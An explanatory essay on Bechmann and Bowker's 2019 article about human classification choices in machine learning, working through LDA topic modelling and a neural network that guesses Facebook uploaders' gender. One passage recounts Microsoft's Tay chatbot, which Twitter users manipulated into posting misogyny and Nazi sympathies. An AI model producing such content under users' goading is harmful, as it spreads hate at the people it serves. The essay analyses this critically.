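# Bechmann and Bowker's "Unsupervised by any other name": human classification choices inside machine learning

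## The article's argument and its five steps

*Unsupervised by any other name* is a 2019 article by Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey C. Bowker about the human decisions inside machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Bechmann and Bowker argue that people steer this software, mostly by deciding which categories exist, what belongs in them, and which data never reach the model. This is true, they argue, even though promoters often describe the software as autonomous and one family of methods is called "unsupervised". This concerns them because social media companies use these methods to profile people and to pick the posts and advertisements each person sees. An early decision about categories can therefore lead to discrimination that nobody on the project intended.

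The article appeared online in February 2019 in the journal *Big Data & Society* (volume 6, issue 1), as part of a special theme on "datafied" knowledge, which people derive from digital traces of everyday activity. The theme's editors, Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, Mikkel Flyverbom and Rasmus Helles, examined and rejected the "familiar grand claims of datafication" in *Datafied knowledge production* (2019). In announcing the theme, they suggested that old questions about method and about what anyone can know still apply to new data and techniques.

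Bechmann, of Aarhus University in Denmark, studies social media using large datasets. Her earlier work includes software for gathering Facebook and Instagram data and research on what people post and see on Facebook. Bowker, then a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, has spent much of his career studying the values people build into databases and technical standards, often with the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. The article's theory comes largely from Bowker and Star's 1999 book, *Sorting Things Out*.

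### Supervised and unsupervised learning

Suppose someone inherits several thousand family photographs, and an aunt has written the occasion (wedding, birthday, holiday) on the back of a few hundred of them. The heir can train a program on those few hundred and have it guess the occasion for the rest. This is supervised learning, which means training a model on examples that already carry the answer it should learn to give. If the aunt had written nothing, the heir could still have a program group similar pictures. This is unsupervised learning, which means finding groups or patterns in data that carry no such answers.

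The second program may well find groups that nobody had thought of, but the piles it makes from the same box depend on people's choices. With many methods, the heir has to say how many piles there should be. Someone also has to decide whether "similar" refers to colours, faces or dates, and whether the blurred prints stay in the box. Once the piles are ready, someone has to look through the seventh, for example, and decide that it is "the seaside" and not "people squinting".

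People who build such models know this, and use "unsupervised" as a technical term meaning only that the data came without answers. Bechmann and Bowker criticise the looser meaning the word has picked up, in which an unsupervised method reveals the structure of the data without anyone's judgement. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, warns against the same idea, writing that conclusions from unsupervised learning are not "somehow more pure or rational", because developers adjust the weights and parameters and compare the performance of different models.

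"Classification" also has more than one meaning. In machine learning, a classification task is something like deciding whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. Ciston reserves the word on its own for something wider, the ways in which people sort and get sorted and in which some categories come to look natural. Bechmann and Bowker also use it in this wide sense, for any decision that fixes which categories exist and who falls into them, whether or not a model makes it. This definition is so wide that almost any choice in a project qualifies, including throwing away the blurred prints. The article is at its best when it addresses the more useful question of which choices put some group of people at a disadvantage.

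### What categories leave out

Bowker and Star argue that nobody can do without categories, and that the problem is what a given set of them leaves out. Whoever designs a form or a database is, in their words, "deciding what will be visible and invisible in the systems". If there is no box for a trait, it isn't recorded, so nobody can count the people who have it or notice that the system treats them badly.

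Every classification scheme also needs a residual category, an "other" that holds whatever fits nowhere else. People at the margins of a society's usual categories tend to land there. The law protects some of them from discrimination by naming protected classes, such as those defined by sex or race. Bechmann and Bowker list several groups that computer systems usually ignore: left-handed people, people with allergies, people whom a model predicts to be depressed or soon to be pregnant, and people who are receptive to campaign messages. Unlike left-handed people, those whom a model has marked as receptive to a campaign have no way of knowing that they belong to the group, so they could hardly complain of unequal treatment.

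Categories also vary with context. An American scheme will miss distinctions that matter in India, Egypt or Korea. One person belongs to many categories, and some of them conflict, because people behave differently in different company. Bechmann and Bowker's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after 16 hours, by which time it was posting misogyny and Nazi sympathies. The usual explanation is that Tay learned from bad input. Bechmann and Bowker add that the situation had changed because teenagers had turned an ordinary Twitter conversation into a game of getting the bot to misbehave, and Tay had no way to detect the change.

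The choice of how many categories to use also matters. Too few make the information useless, while too many lead people filling in a form to answer carelessly or with a slant. Bechmann and Bowker argue that this problem persists when software fills in the form, and that bias and randomness even increase, but they don't measure this. They are more cautious in their claims about the people who label training data for small fees on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Research from the 1960s suggested that categorising is subjective and differs from one site to the next, and they acknowledge that they are assuming the same is true of today's labelling industry.

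### The claim that big data needs no categories

The article begins with the old habit of equating knowledge with classification, as in Mendeleev's table of the elements in chemistry and the Linnaean system in biology. Bechmann and Bowker contrast this tradition with the view that very large collections of data make classification unnecessary. They attribute that view to Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, who wrote in a 2008 essay that "the data deluge makes the scientific method obsolete", and to the social philosopher Bruno Latour, whom they place at the opposite end of the spectrum. They also cite the internet writer Clay Shirky for a 2005 essay called "Ontology is overrated" (an ontology here is a fixed scheme of categories). They cover all three in a single sentence and do not discuss anyone's reasons.

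Bechmann and Bowker reply with a series of steps at which classification still happens. The first is data collection. Anyone who studies society through a platform has already divided it into users, who are interesting and within reach, and non-users, who are neither. This division is easy to overlook on platforms as large as Twitter, which carried some 500 million posts a day in 2018, and Facebook, which had 2.3 billion active users. A statistician would call the exclusion of non-users a sampling problem. Calling it classification adds that non-users are a very large residual category.

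The next step is data cleaning. Bechmann and Bowker draw on a 2014 doctoral thesis by the anthropologist Antonia Walford, who studied how scientists handle data from sensors in the canopy of the Brazilian rainforest. The scientists set a permitted range for each kind of reading and exclude anything outside it from the database. Most strange readings presumably come from faulty instruments, so a project that kept everything would be worse off. But the same rule would delete the first signs of a real change in the forest before anyone could look at them. Ciston points out more generally that outliers can be accurate, and that whoever defines an outlier is deciding what is normal.

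The third place is the training set. Here Bechmann and Bowker draw on the sociologist Florian Jaton, who followed a group of computer scientists as they designed an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of finding the part of an image that stands out. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), Jaton reports that the problem the algorithm was supposed to solve did not exist at the outset. The scientists arrived at it through long collective work, which produced a reference database that they then used both to shape the algorithm and to measure how well it did. Computer scientists call such a database a ground truth, meaning the set of answers they treat as correct when they train or score a model. According to Bechmann and Bowker, the group wanted to handle complicated photographs with more than one object in focus, and had to get its own training set accepted first. The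 work was rejected because its model did less well than finely tuned rivals on simple pictures with a single focus. Bechmann and Bowker conclude that the authority to say which pictures count was a core part of the process.

Bechmann and Bowker go on to list four things that a company takes for granted when it trains a model on a ground truth of past behaviour in order to decide what a user will want to see next:

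1. A ground truth exists in the first place.
2. A score can show whether the model has reached it.
3. People will repeat their past actions and preferences, across all the different settings in which they use social media.
4. Future behaviour will match the record of past behaviour, without the developers and their system having influenced the users in between.

The first two apply to any model with an answer key. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission an example of how they can fail. If an employer has marked down disabled workers who did their jobs as well as everyone else, a model trained on the employer's records will treat those marks as ground truth and cannot detect the error. The third and fourth are about platforms. Someone who reads about divorce to help a friend may get a month of posts about divorce,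 and will click on a few because they are there. The record then seems to confirm the prediction. Many predictions from past behaviour do come true, but a high score does little to rule out any of the four failures, because it is measured against the same recorded answers.

A ground truth is not necessarily bad because people constructed it. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, argues that biases are not negative from the start. He calls a ground-truth dataset a bias in the sense that it is an outside reference, which defines what a model has to learn and makes its performance measurable. On this view, the question is whether a particular reference suits its purpose. Bechmann and Bowker say little that contradicts this, but their list reads more like an indictment.

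Their most technical reply concerns "dynamic proxy classes", a device from object-oriented programming, in which programmers define types of thing and how each type behaves. (In writing on discrimination, "proxy" instead means a feature that stands in for a correlated one, as a postcode can for race.) Suppose a program contains the category "human". While it runs, it can attach Neanderthals to a stand-in for that category, so that a Neanderthal object then acts like a human one. After many such additions, the categories may have drifted so far from the original set that it can look as if no one ever defined them. Bechmann and Bowker answer that this is "classification work all the way down", and that only the visibility of the work and the amount done in advance vary. This seems right for such programs, since a person still wrote the rule that admits Neanderthals. But dynamic proxy classes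 are ordinary software design, and they aren't direct evidence about models that learn their groupings from data. To extend the argument to those models, Bechmann and Bowker need to look more closely at what developers do.

### The five steps

They divide the work of applying machine learning into five steps, and at each one they ask what is being sorted and by whom. Their word for what they find there is *dispositif*, a term from French philosophy for the whole arrangement of tools, rules, habits and institutions through which one way of ordering things takes hold. The steps, with a typical decision for each, are these:

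1. Defining the task and its outcomes. Developers decide what the model should find or predict and how many different answers it can give, and in doing so they often favour frequent patterns over marginal ones.
2. Choosing the data. They decide which records and variables go in, for instance by dropping some kinds of material as meaningless.
3. Selecting the model. They build a new one or take one that somebody else has already trained, in which case they also take over whatever biases it acquired from its earlier data, usually without documentation.
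4. Preparing the data. They put everything into the form that the model requires, for instance by translating all texts into one language, at the cost of nuances in the original.
5. Training and deployment. They interpret what comes out, decide which errors matter, and then change the thresholds, add data or train the model again.

Bechmann and Bowker do not insist on this order, and a developer who is dissatisfied with the results can return from any step to an earlier one. This loop deserves more attention than they give it, because a developer who finds a result unsatisfactory must already have some idea of what a sensible result would look like, and each round brings the model closer to that idea.

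Bechmann and Bowker borrow most of their scheme, as they show in a table that compares their steps with three earlier accounts. They take the idea of a sequence from Lehr and Ohm's *Playing with the Data* (2017), which was written for legal scholars. Lehr and Ohm's stages run from defining the problem through collecting, cleaning and partitioning the data to selecting, training and deploying the model. Bechmann and Bowker also credit them with observing that social and political factors can enter at many of these stages.

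Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska held focus groups with 50 people from news media and universities about what newsrooms should disclose when they use algorithms. In a summary for the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos named four layers: the data, the model, the inferences (with their errors and uncertainty) and the interface that readers see. In their table, Bechmann and Bowker include a detailed list from this study of things that people set by hand, including thresholds and the weight of each feature.

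The link between technical steps and discrimination comes from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. They were writing about employment, where a company that wants software to find "good" staff must first define "good" in measurable terms, and each definition can help or hurt protected classes to a different degree. In their testimony, they give the example of Evolv, a firm that predicted how soon employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but left it out because distance could be a proxy for race in segregated cities. Barocas and Selbst also describe "masking", in which an employer hides deliberate discrimination behind innocent-looking variables, though they consider unintentional discrimination more common and more pressing.

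Bechmann and Bowker's first addition is to ask the question about categories at every step, not only when outcomes are defined. They also combine training and deployment into one step, which leaves out some questions about deployment. Their table matches this step with masking and with Diakopoulos and Koliska's interface layer, which covers what users can see, adjust or switch off. But the decisions they list for the step are about interpreting scores and errors, resetting thresholds and retraining, and don't include masking or the interface. The framework covers a system's development much better than its use after release.

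Bechmann and Bowker's other addition is to study the work process from the inside. Researchers who suspect discrimination usually test systems like Facebook's algorithm from the outside, because they cannot inspect them. Borrowing from participant observation, Bechmann and Bowker recorded the choices made in one of their own labs during two projects with Facebook data. One used unsupervised learning to sort texts by topic, and the other used supervised learning to predict the gender of people who had uploaded pictures. They present both projects as illustrations of the framework, not as empirical findings in their own right.

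## First case: sorting Facebook posts into topics

Bechmann's lab wanted to know what people see in their Facebook News Feed, the stream of posts and links that Facebook's algorithm picks for each user. The feeds held too much text to read, so the lab used a topic model, an unsupervised method that describes texts as mixtures of topics, where each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Bechmann and Bowker present the work as a trial run of profiling, because anyone who knows what a population sees can tailor messages to go viral in it.

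Bechmann and Bowker mistakenly call their model "Text2vec", which is the name of a software package for the R programming language. The package offers several methods, according to its entry in R's main software archive (CRAN's *text2vec*, 2025). The lab used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but much of this case is about the model's settings, which readers can't learn from the package's name.

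### How LDA works

LDA uses a made-up account of writing, in which a writer has a fixed stock of topics and chooses each word by rolling two loaded dice. The first die picks a topic, and the second, which belongs to that topic, picks a word. The account is useful because software can run it backwards, from the words to the topics that would have made those words likely.

Maier, Waldherr and colleagues, in *Applying LDA topic modeling in communication research*, set out the story in steps:

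1. For each topic $k$, from 1 to $K$, draw a list of word probabilities: $\varphi_k \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\beta)$.
2. For each text $d$, draw a list of topic shares: $\theta_d \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$.
3. For each word position $i$ in text $d$, draw a topic, $z_{d,i} \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta_d)$, and then draw a word from that topic, $w_{d,i} \sim \text{Categorical}(\varphi_{z_{d,i}})$.

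The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". $K$ is the number of topics. Each $\varphi_k$ holds one probability for every word in the vocabulary, and each $\theta_d$ holds one share for every topic; both lists add up to 1. A categorical distribution is the loaded die. A Dirichlet distribution is a way of making such dice at random, and the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how lopsided they come out. With a small $\alpha$, most texts stick to a few topics, and with a small $\beta$, most topics stick to a few words. The chance that a given word in text $d$ is the word $w$ is then

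$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{d,k}\,\varphi_{k,w}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is topic $k$'s share of the text and $\varphi_{k,w}$ is the probability of $w$ within that topic.

In a real project the analyst has only the words, and LDA ignores their order. In one common procedure, the software first gives every word a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly, drawing a new topic for each. A topic is more likely to be drawn the more words in that text already have it, and the more often the same word has it elsewhere. After many rounds, words that often appear in the same texts tend to share a topic.

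Here is an invented example, with eight posts cut down to three words each:

1. vote, minister, tax
2. vote, minister, school
3. vote, minister, budget
4. family, cake, birthday
5. family, cake, photo
6. family, cake, garden
7. family, Eid, mosque
8. family, Eid, prayer

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each post belongs wholly to one topic, and that a word's probability is its share of the words in that topic. The groupings that fit best are these:

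| Topics requested | Topic | Posts | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | 1–3 | vote 1/3, minister 1/3, the others 1/9 each |
| Two | B | 4–8 | family 1/3, cake 1/5, Eid 2/15, the others 1/15 each |
| Three | A | 1–3 | as above |
| Three | B | 4–6 | family 1/3, cake 1/3, the others 1/9 each |
| Three | C | 7–8 | family 1/3, Eid 1/3, mosque 1/6, prayer 1/6 |

Full LDA also allows a post to mix topics. In the two-topic version, a ninth post that read "minister, family, cake" might be one-third topic A and two-thirds topic B. The formula would then give "cake" a probability of 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 2/15.

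With two topics, an analyst who glances at the top of list B will probably call it "birthdays", which hides the posts about Eid. With three, the Eid posts have their own topic. Neither version is a mistake. We can't choose between them by how well they fit these same posts, because more topics will always fit at least as well, up to the absurd point where every post is its own topic. It also isn't obvious which version is better for the people who wrote posts 7 and 8. A separate topic lets a platform check whether it is treating these people badly, but it also lets an advertiser single them out.

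### The choices behind the topics

The number of topics comes first on Bechmann and Bowker's list of human choices. According to Maier and colleagues, the researcher has to choose this number, $K$, and the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, all three strongly affect the result, and there is no standard statistical procedure for choosing them. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) describes how each new topic "chips away at existing topics" until one of them splits.

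The same work shows that the choice of texts also matters. Topics drawn from a whole collection of writing about beer mostly separated one style of beer from another, and flavour differences among India pale ales became too diffuse to measure. Topics drawn from a national sample of News Feeds could blur a small group's interests in the same way.

Analysts clean the text before any of this. They usually remove punctuation, very common words and very rare ones, and often cut words to their stems, so that "contaminating" and "contamination" both become "contamin". Suppose the analyst in the invented example drops every word that occurs in fewer than three posts, leaving only "vote", "minister", "family" and "cake". Posts 7 and 8 now each contain only the word "family", so the model can't find a topic about Eid, however many topics the analyst chooses. Dropping rare words is still useful, because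 many are typing errors and give a model little to work with.

Denny and Spirling's *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning* (2018), an early systematic study of these decisions in political science, reported "profound effects" on the results of real models. Marciniak's *Computational text analysis* (2016) gave a smaller example from a study of public debate about big data. Treating frequent word pairs such as "Big Data" as single words enlarged the dictionary by about 30 percent and changed the topics.

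The lab also put all its texts into one language. Danish uses *parti* for a political party and *fest* for a celebration, but an English translation would turn both into "party". Because LDA ignores word order, it could distinguish the two meanings only by the surrounding words.

Another choice was to remove people who share very much or very little. Bechmann and Bowker note that these people could have been useful for checking whether the categories were valid. They list the choices from both of their projects in one table, so this choice may belong to the picture experiment.

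The lab also cleaned the data with a prior idea of what a "meaningful" cluster would look like, and afterwards sorted the clusters by hand under broader headings. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that picking settings because the results agree with what the analyst already believes introduces subjective bias. They recommend trying many settings and seeing which findings persist.

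Social scientists call a thorough version of this a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes the procedure as listing every decision, finding legitimate alternatives, discarding the implausible combinations and running the rest. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, give the example of a study that claimed hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 versions of the analysis and found that the claim depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers.

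Topic model results can also change when people make all the same choices, which is a problem for an account centred on human decisions. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI in education, reran LDA from new random starts with everything else fixed. Matching topics overlapped by only about 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical word lists. Two ten-word lists with that overlap share roughly five words.

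Even if LDA produced similar topics on every run, that wouldn't prove much about their accuracy. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 collections of artificial texts using the process LDA assumes, so they knew the true topics. They then fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. The topics from different runs were generally more similar to each other than to the true topics.

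The effect of analysts' choices can also be overstated. Linde and colleagues recount a dispute from 2025, in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion combinations of decisions and concluded that findings in political science were fragile. Auspurg objected that many of the combinations were unjustified, for instance because they violated the assumptions of the statistical models. The results were steadier when most of those combinations were removed. So the number of choices available to an analyst is a poor guide to how much the conclusion depends on them.

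### The panel of 1,000 Danes

In the companion study to this case, *Are We Exposed to the Same "News" in the News Feed?* (2018), Bechmann and Nielbo looked for filter bubbles in 14 days of News Feeds from 1,000 Danes. They defined filter bubbles as segments of content that don't overlap with what other people see, and they counted anything the algorithm showed the user as "news".

They measured overlap in two ways. They found less than 10 percent of the participants in a filter bubble when they compared the sources of links, but 27.8 percent when they compared the meaning of the content. The media scholar Axel Bruns heard Bechmann present the work at two conferences. He mentions LDA as one of the tools for the second measure in *Analysing Filter Bubbles in the Facebook Newsfeed* (2017).

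This result is surprising, because two people can read about the same strike in different newspapers and share the meaning without sharing a link. Perhaps the measure of meaning also picked up what friends wrote, which varies far more than the list of popular news sites. Bruns (2018), in *Filter Bubbles on Danish Facebook?*, reports limited overlap between the people each measure placed in a bubble, and adds that the link figure changed with the threshold for calling something a bubble. The reported share of Danes in filter bubbles could be below 10 percent if a bubble had to show up on both measures, or as high as about 38 percent if either were enough.

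"Bubble" may also be a misleading term. In the 2017 version of the analysis, most feeds formed one large shared space of meaning and the rest were highly idiosyncratic, so the people outside that space were mostly loners rather than members of rival camps. The best predictors of being in a bubble were the numbers of friends, group memberships and liked pages, and people with fewer of these were more likely to fall outside the shared space. Removing people who share very little therefore looks less harmless, because if the lab applied that rule to these data, it may have excluded some of the people most likely to be in a bubble.

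Bechmann and Nielbo describe the sample as mirroring the Danish Facebook population. Bruns wrote in a 2018 note that the participants were volunteers, slightly older and more educated than the average Dane, and not entirely representative of the country. Both descriptions may be right, since the first compares the sample with Danish Facebook users and the second with Danes overall. Repeating the study with a better sample would be hard because Facebook has since closed the interface through which the researchers collected the data, as Bechmann explains in *The Epistemology of the Facebook News Feed as a News Source* (2018).

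Age, gender, education and area of residence, each taken alone, did not significantly predict being in a bubble. This result bears only indirectly on Bechmann and Bowker's most serious charge in this case, that "already marginalized groups are potentially underrepresented" because people control so much of the process. They don't measure underrepresentation, though they could have counted how many posts from each group every cleaning rule removed, or checked whether the topics described some groups' posts worse than others'. The four traits also leave out religion and mother tongue, and a topic model that works in one language seems most likely to fail people because of those.

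Their explanation is also doubtful. In the invented example, Eid disappeared because it was rare, and it reappeared when an analyst asked for a third topic. Human control can hide a small group, but a method that learns from frequent patterns will often do so on its own.

### Is the model "extremely supervised"?

Bechmann and Bowker conclude that choices like these make a seemingly unsupervised model "extremely supervised". This is false in the technical sense, because nobody gave the model any labelled posts. Shadrova is far more hostile to topic models in *Topic models do not model topics*, but even she calls them unsupervised.

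The word "extremely" is also hard to defend. If a lab asks for 50 topics over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, LDA estimates a million word probabilities, while the analyst makes perhaps a dozen choices. In a supervised project, people might first have to label thousands of posts.

But Bechmann and Bowker are criticizing rhetoric that presents the model as autonomous, which can influence even people who know better. Marciniak made all the decisions in his own project, yet he noticed that the finished diagrams made topics he calls "subjective fictions" look objective. One of the lab's habits also comes close to supervision in the technical sense. Analysts who adjust the data cleaning until the clusters look "meaningful" are comparing the output with an unwritten answer key. Bechmann and Bowker are right that people steer the model, but their claim is wrong if it means that this steering amounts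 to supervised learning.

Pääkkönen and Ylikoski (2020) argue in *Humanistic interpretation and machine learning* that topic models can make interpretation more objective, even though researchers still use their own judgement to steer them. They compare topic modelling with close reading, where a scholar reads the texts and reports what they mean. Such a reader can't show every step that led to the interpretation, other readers can defend different interpretations of the same texts, and nobody can read a million posts. The traditional remedy is to sort passages into categories by fixed rules. But when the sociologist Richard Biernacki tried to replicate three well-known studies that did this, he found that the researchers had applied their categories unsystematically, in ways that confirmed their theories.

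A topic model postpones interpretation until the software has found patterns in the words. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski distinguish "topic realists", who think the topics are really in the texts, from "topic instrumentalists", who treat them as a useful way to navigate the texts. They argue that on either view, the output becomes evidence only once the researcher has gone back and engaged with the texts. Topic modeling still makes the analysis more objective, because it can find things the researcher didn't expect, in far more text than anyone could read. Its decisions are also explicit enough for others to inspect and challenge, for example by rerunning the analysis with three topics instead of two, which isn't possible with a person's reading.

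This seems a better account of the choices than one that treats them mainly as a threat, but it depends on researchers reporting them and on critics having the data. Shadrova doubts that reporting and data are enough. She argues that people see patterns in random lists of words and prefer the ones they already believed in, and that there are too many possible models for anyone to check a fair share of them. She allows that commercial users differ, because a shop that recommends products by topic can see whether customers' behaviour changes. A topic may therefore not have to mean anything to be useful for the profiling that worries Bechmann and Bowker, if it helps sell products.

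### When a language model does the sorting

Researchers still use LDA on this kind of material. Steensen, Kalsnes and colleagues (2026), in *News Diversity Across Platforms*, applied it to 224,905 Norwegian news articles and the matching posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Researchers can now also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to name the topics in a set of texts. They then don't need to set $K$, but they still have to decide how fine the categories should be. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) explains that they can do this by putting sample topics into the prompt.

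The wording of the prompt can also matter. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) tested a topic model guided by a small language model, using five prompts and five random starts for each. Rewording the prompt had no more effect on how well the words in a topic fit together than a new random start did. An analyst who checked only whether each topic made sense would have missed the prompt's effect on how much the topics differed from one another, where it explained about ten times as much of the variation as the random start.

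*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared language models with LDA by how much people learned about a collection of documents. The language models of the time produced more readable topics than LDA, but on specialised material the topics were too generic for users to learn much from them. Human supervision improved the topics but took more work.

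The largest test of analysts' choices concerns a related task, in which a language model assigns texts to existing categories. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example whether Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smaller ones for about half. The risk fell as models improved, so it is probably lower with the models of late 2026. The study counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels would have given, which assumes that the human labels were correct.

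Prompt wording explained less than 1 percent of the variation in this accidental risk, and the nature of the task explained 21 percent. Prompts can still be misused, because a dishonest researcher can try several prompts and models and keep whichever gives the desired answer, rather than using one prompt and accepting the result. With the models and prompts they had tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

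Using only human labels was often the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when the researchers pooled human and machine labels without a statistical correction. But small samples miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels, about a fifth of all conclusions were wrong.

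## Second case: guessing an uploader's gender from pictures

Bechmann and Bowker's second case is a supervised task. The lab gave a neural network random Facebook pictures, each labelled with the gender of the person who had uploaded it, and trained the network to predict that label for other pictures. The uploader might not appear in the picture, so the network had to rely on what men and women tend to post.

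Bechmann and Bowker picked this task because it looks like the opposite of topic modelling. In topic modelling, an analyst names the topics after the software has found them, whereas here the developers fixed the possible answers, "female" and "male", before training began. People obviously shape a supervised model, since they supply its answers, so the more interesting question is who gets misclassified and why.

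### How the network scores a picture

The lab used Inception v3, a convolutional neural network (CNN) from Google. CNNs are widely used to recognise what is in images. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. The network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. For example, if a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, slides across a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 10, 200 and 200, it produces 0, 190 and 0. The filter responds only at the edge, where dark meets light.

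The next layer applies its own filters to these results and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to combinations of those, and eventually to shapes such as wheels or faces. The weights are set by the software during training rather than by hand, through repeated adjustments in whatever direction reduces the errors on the labelled pictures. According to *Combining textual and visual representations*, a CNN can capture a pattern wherever it occurs in the image, and developers can reuse the patterns it has learned for a related task.

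The last layer gives each class a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If a picture scores 0.4 for "female" and 0 for "male", the probability of "female" is about 1.49 / (1.49 + 1), or 0.60. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the network cannot output "neither", even for a picture of a brick wall. Someone also has to choose the threshold for assigning a gender. With a threshold of 0.5, the system classifies this uploader as a woman, but with a threshold of 0.8 it assigns no gender.

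### The 2017 results

Bechmann had described an earlier run of this task, with other networks, in her part of a conference panel by Tiidenberg, Markham and colleagues, *Shifts in Socially Mediated Visual Cultures* (2017). The lab had about 350,000 pictures from 1,000 Danes, apparently the same group as in the News Feed study. With profile pictures included, three CNNs guessed the uploader's gender with similar accuracy: AlexNet was correct for 66.9 percent of pictures, VGG for 66.5 percent and GoogLeNet for 65.7 percent. The lab then removed the profile pictures, which are the most likely to reveal gender, and balanced the sexes by taking a random subset of the rest. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 55.33 percent overall, with 57.28 percent for women and 52.49 percent for men.

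The lab removed the profile pictures and balanced the data at the same time, so the missing profile pictures may not explain the drop. Before the balancing, women's pictures were much more common. The median woman had uploaded 150 pictures and the median man 52, not counting profile pictures. If a program had answered "female" every time, its accuracy would have equaled women's share of the pictures. With a share of two-thirds, it would have matched AlexNet's first score. Bechmann doesn't give the share, so we can't tell how much the three networks had learned, and comparing their scores with a coin toss is misleading.

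The second score has a similar problem. Suppose the two rates are the shares of women's and men's pictures that AlexNet classified correctly. If half of the test pictures had come from women, the overall accuracy would be the average of the two rates, 54.9 percent. An overall accuracy of 55.33 percent means that about 59 percent came from women, so always answering "female" would have beaten AlexNet. If the rates are instead the shares of AlexNet's "female" and "male" answers that were correct, about 53 percent of the test pictures came from women, and AlexNet did slightly better than always answering "female" would have. Bechmann judged the network only marginally better than random, which may still overstate its performance.

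Weak guesses about single pictures can add up to a good guess about the person who uploaded them. Bechmann deliberately made the task hard by using single pictures and leaving out metadata, but a platform can combine guesses across a user's whole album. If each guess were independent and right 55 percent of the time, a majority vote would be right about 76 percent of the time over 51 pictures and about 89 percent over 151. The real gain would be smaller because one person's pictures resemble each other.

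In *Inferring User Gender from User Generated Visual Content*, Semedo, Magalhães and Martins (2018) found that several pictures worked better than one. Their best method reached 90.9 percent with 12 Instagram pictures per user. But their test set held only about 55 profiles, and the "correct" genders came from crowd workers who had looked at the pictures and biographies. The researchers dropped any profile on which the workers couldn't agree, which removed many of the hardest cases from the test.

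### Babies, alcohol and gorillas

Bechmann and Bowker describe two kinds of mistake. A false negative leaves people out of a class they belong to, and a false positive puts people in a class they don't belong to. With only two classes, every mistake is both, so if the network attributes a man's picture to a woman, it makes a false negative for men and a false positive for women.

In the 2017 run, Bechmann found more baby pictures among the men's pictures that AlexNet misclassified as women's than among those it classified correctly. Among women's pictures, alcoholic drinks were more common in those it misclassified as men's. This is what we'd expect from a network that associates babies with women and drinking with men. But Bechmann called the results very preliminary and gave no counts. Since AlexNet got nearly half of the pictures wrong, a small surplus of babies among the errors could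 easily be chance.

The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose women uploaded 70 of every 100 baby pictures. If a network can use only the baby to guess the uploader's gender, it will be right most often by always predicting "female", which is correct for the 70 pictures from women and wrong for the 30 from men. Training rewards this prediction, whatever the developers believe about fathers. Combining the predictions for each picture by vote doesn't help a father whose album is full of his baby, because the predictions are all wrong in the same way, and voting only increases the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

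Bechmann and Bowker write that developers' choices may discriminate along stereotypical lines "because the data in itself show these categorical patterns" and because nobody has built in alternative classes. The first reason seems much stronger than the second, and it isn't really about developers' choices. Developers do choose whether to look at the 30 men and do anything about them. Bechmann and Bowker suggest using such errors to find "non-stereotypic sub-classes" to include in retraining. In 2017, Bechmann also considered training the network to adjust for stereotypical pictures, but she wanted general policies first so that developers wouldn't impose their own politics.

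An accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, though some do far more harm than others. As an example of a false positive, Bechmann and Bowker mention software that categorised people as gorillas, citing Latanya Sweeney's 2013 article "Discrimination in online ad delivery". They almost certainly mean the well-known incident with Google's photo app. If so, the citation is wrong, because the incident happened two years after the article was published. Jacky Alciné, a black web developer, found the label on pictures of himself and a black friend on 28 June 2015, the date given in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Google had launched the service only that May, according to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015). The error doesn't weaken the point about false positives.

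### The choices behind the guess

The most obvious choice was to have only two genders. Bechmann wrote in 2017 that she did this "to mirror a commercial lens", and acknowledged that it suppresses other forms of gender. That reason is fair if the aim is to imitate advertisers. But without a residual category, the experiment can't show how such a system would treat people who are neither men nor women. The system will label each of them as one or the other, and the error rate won't reflect the problem because the labels used to check its answers have the same two categories.

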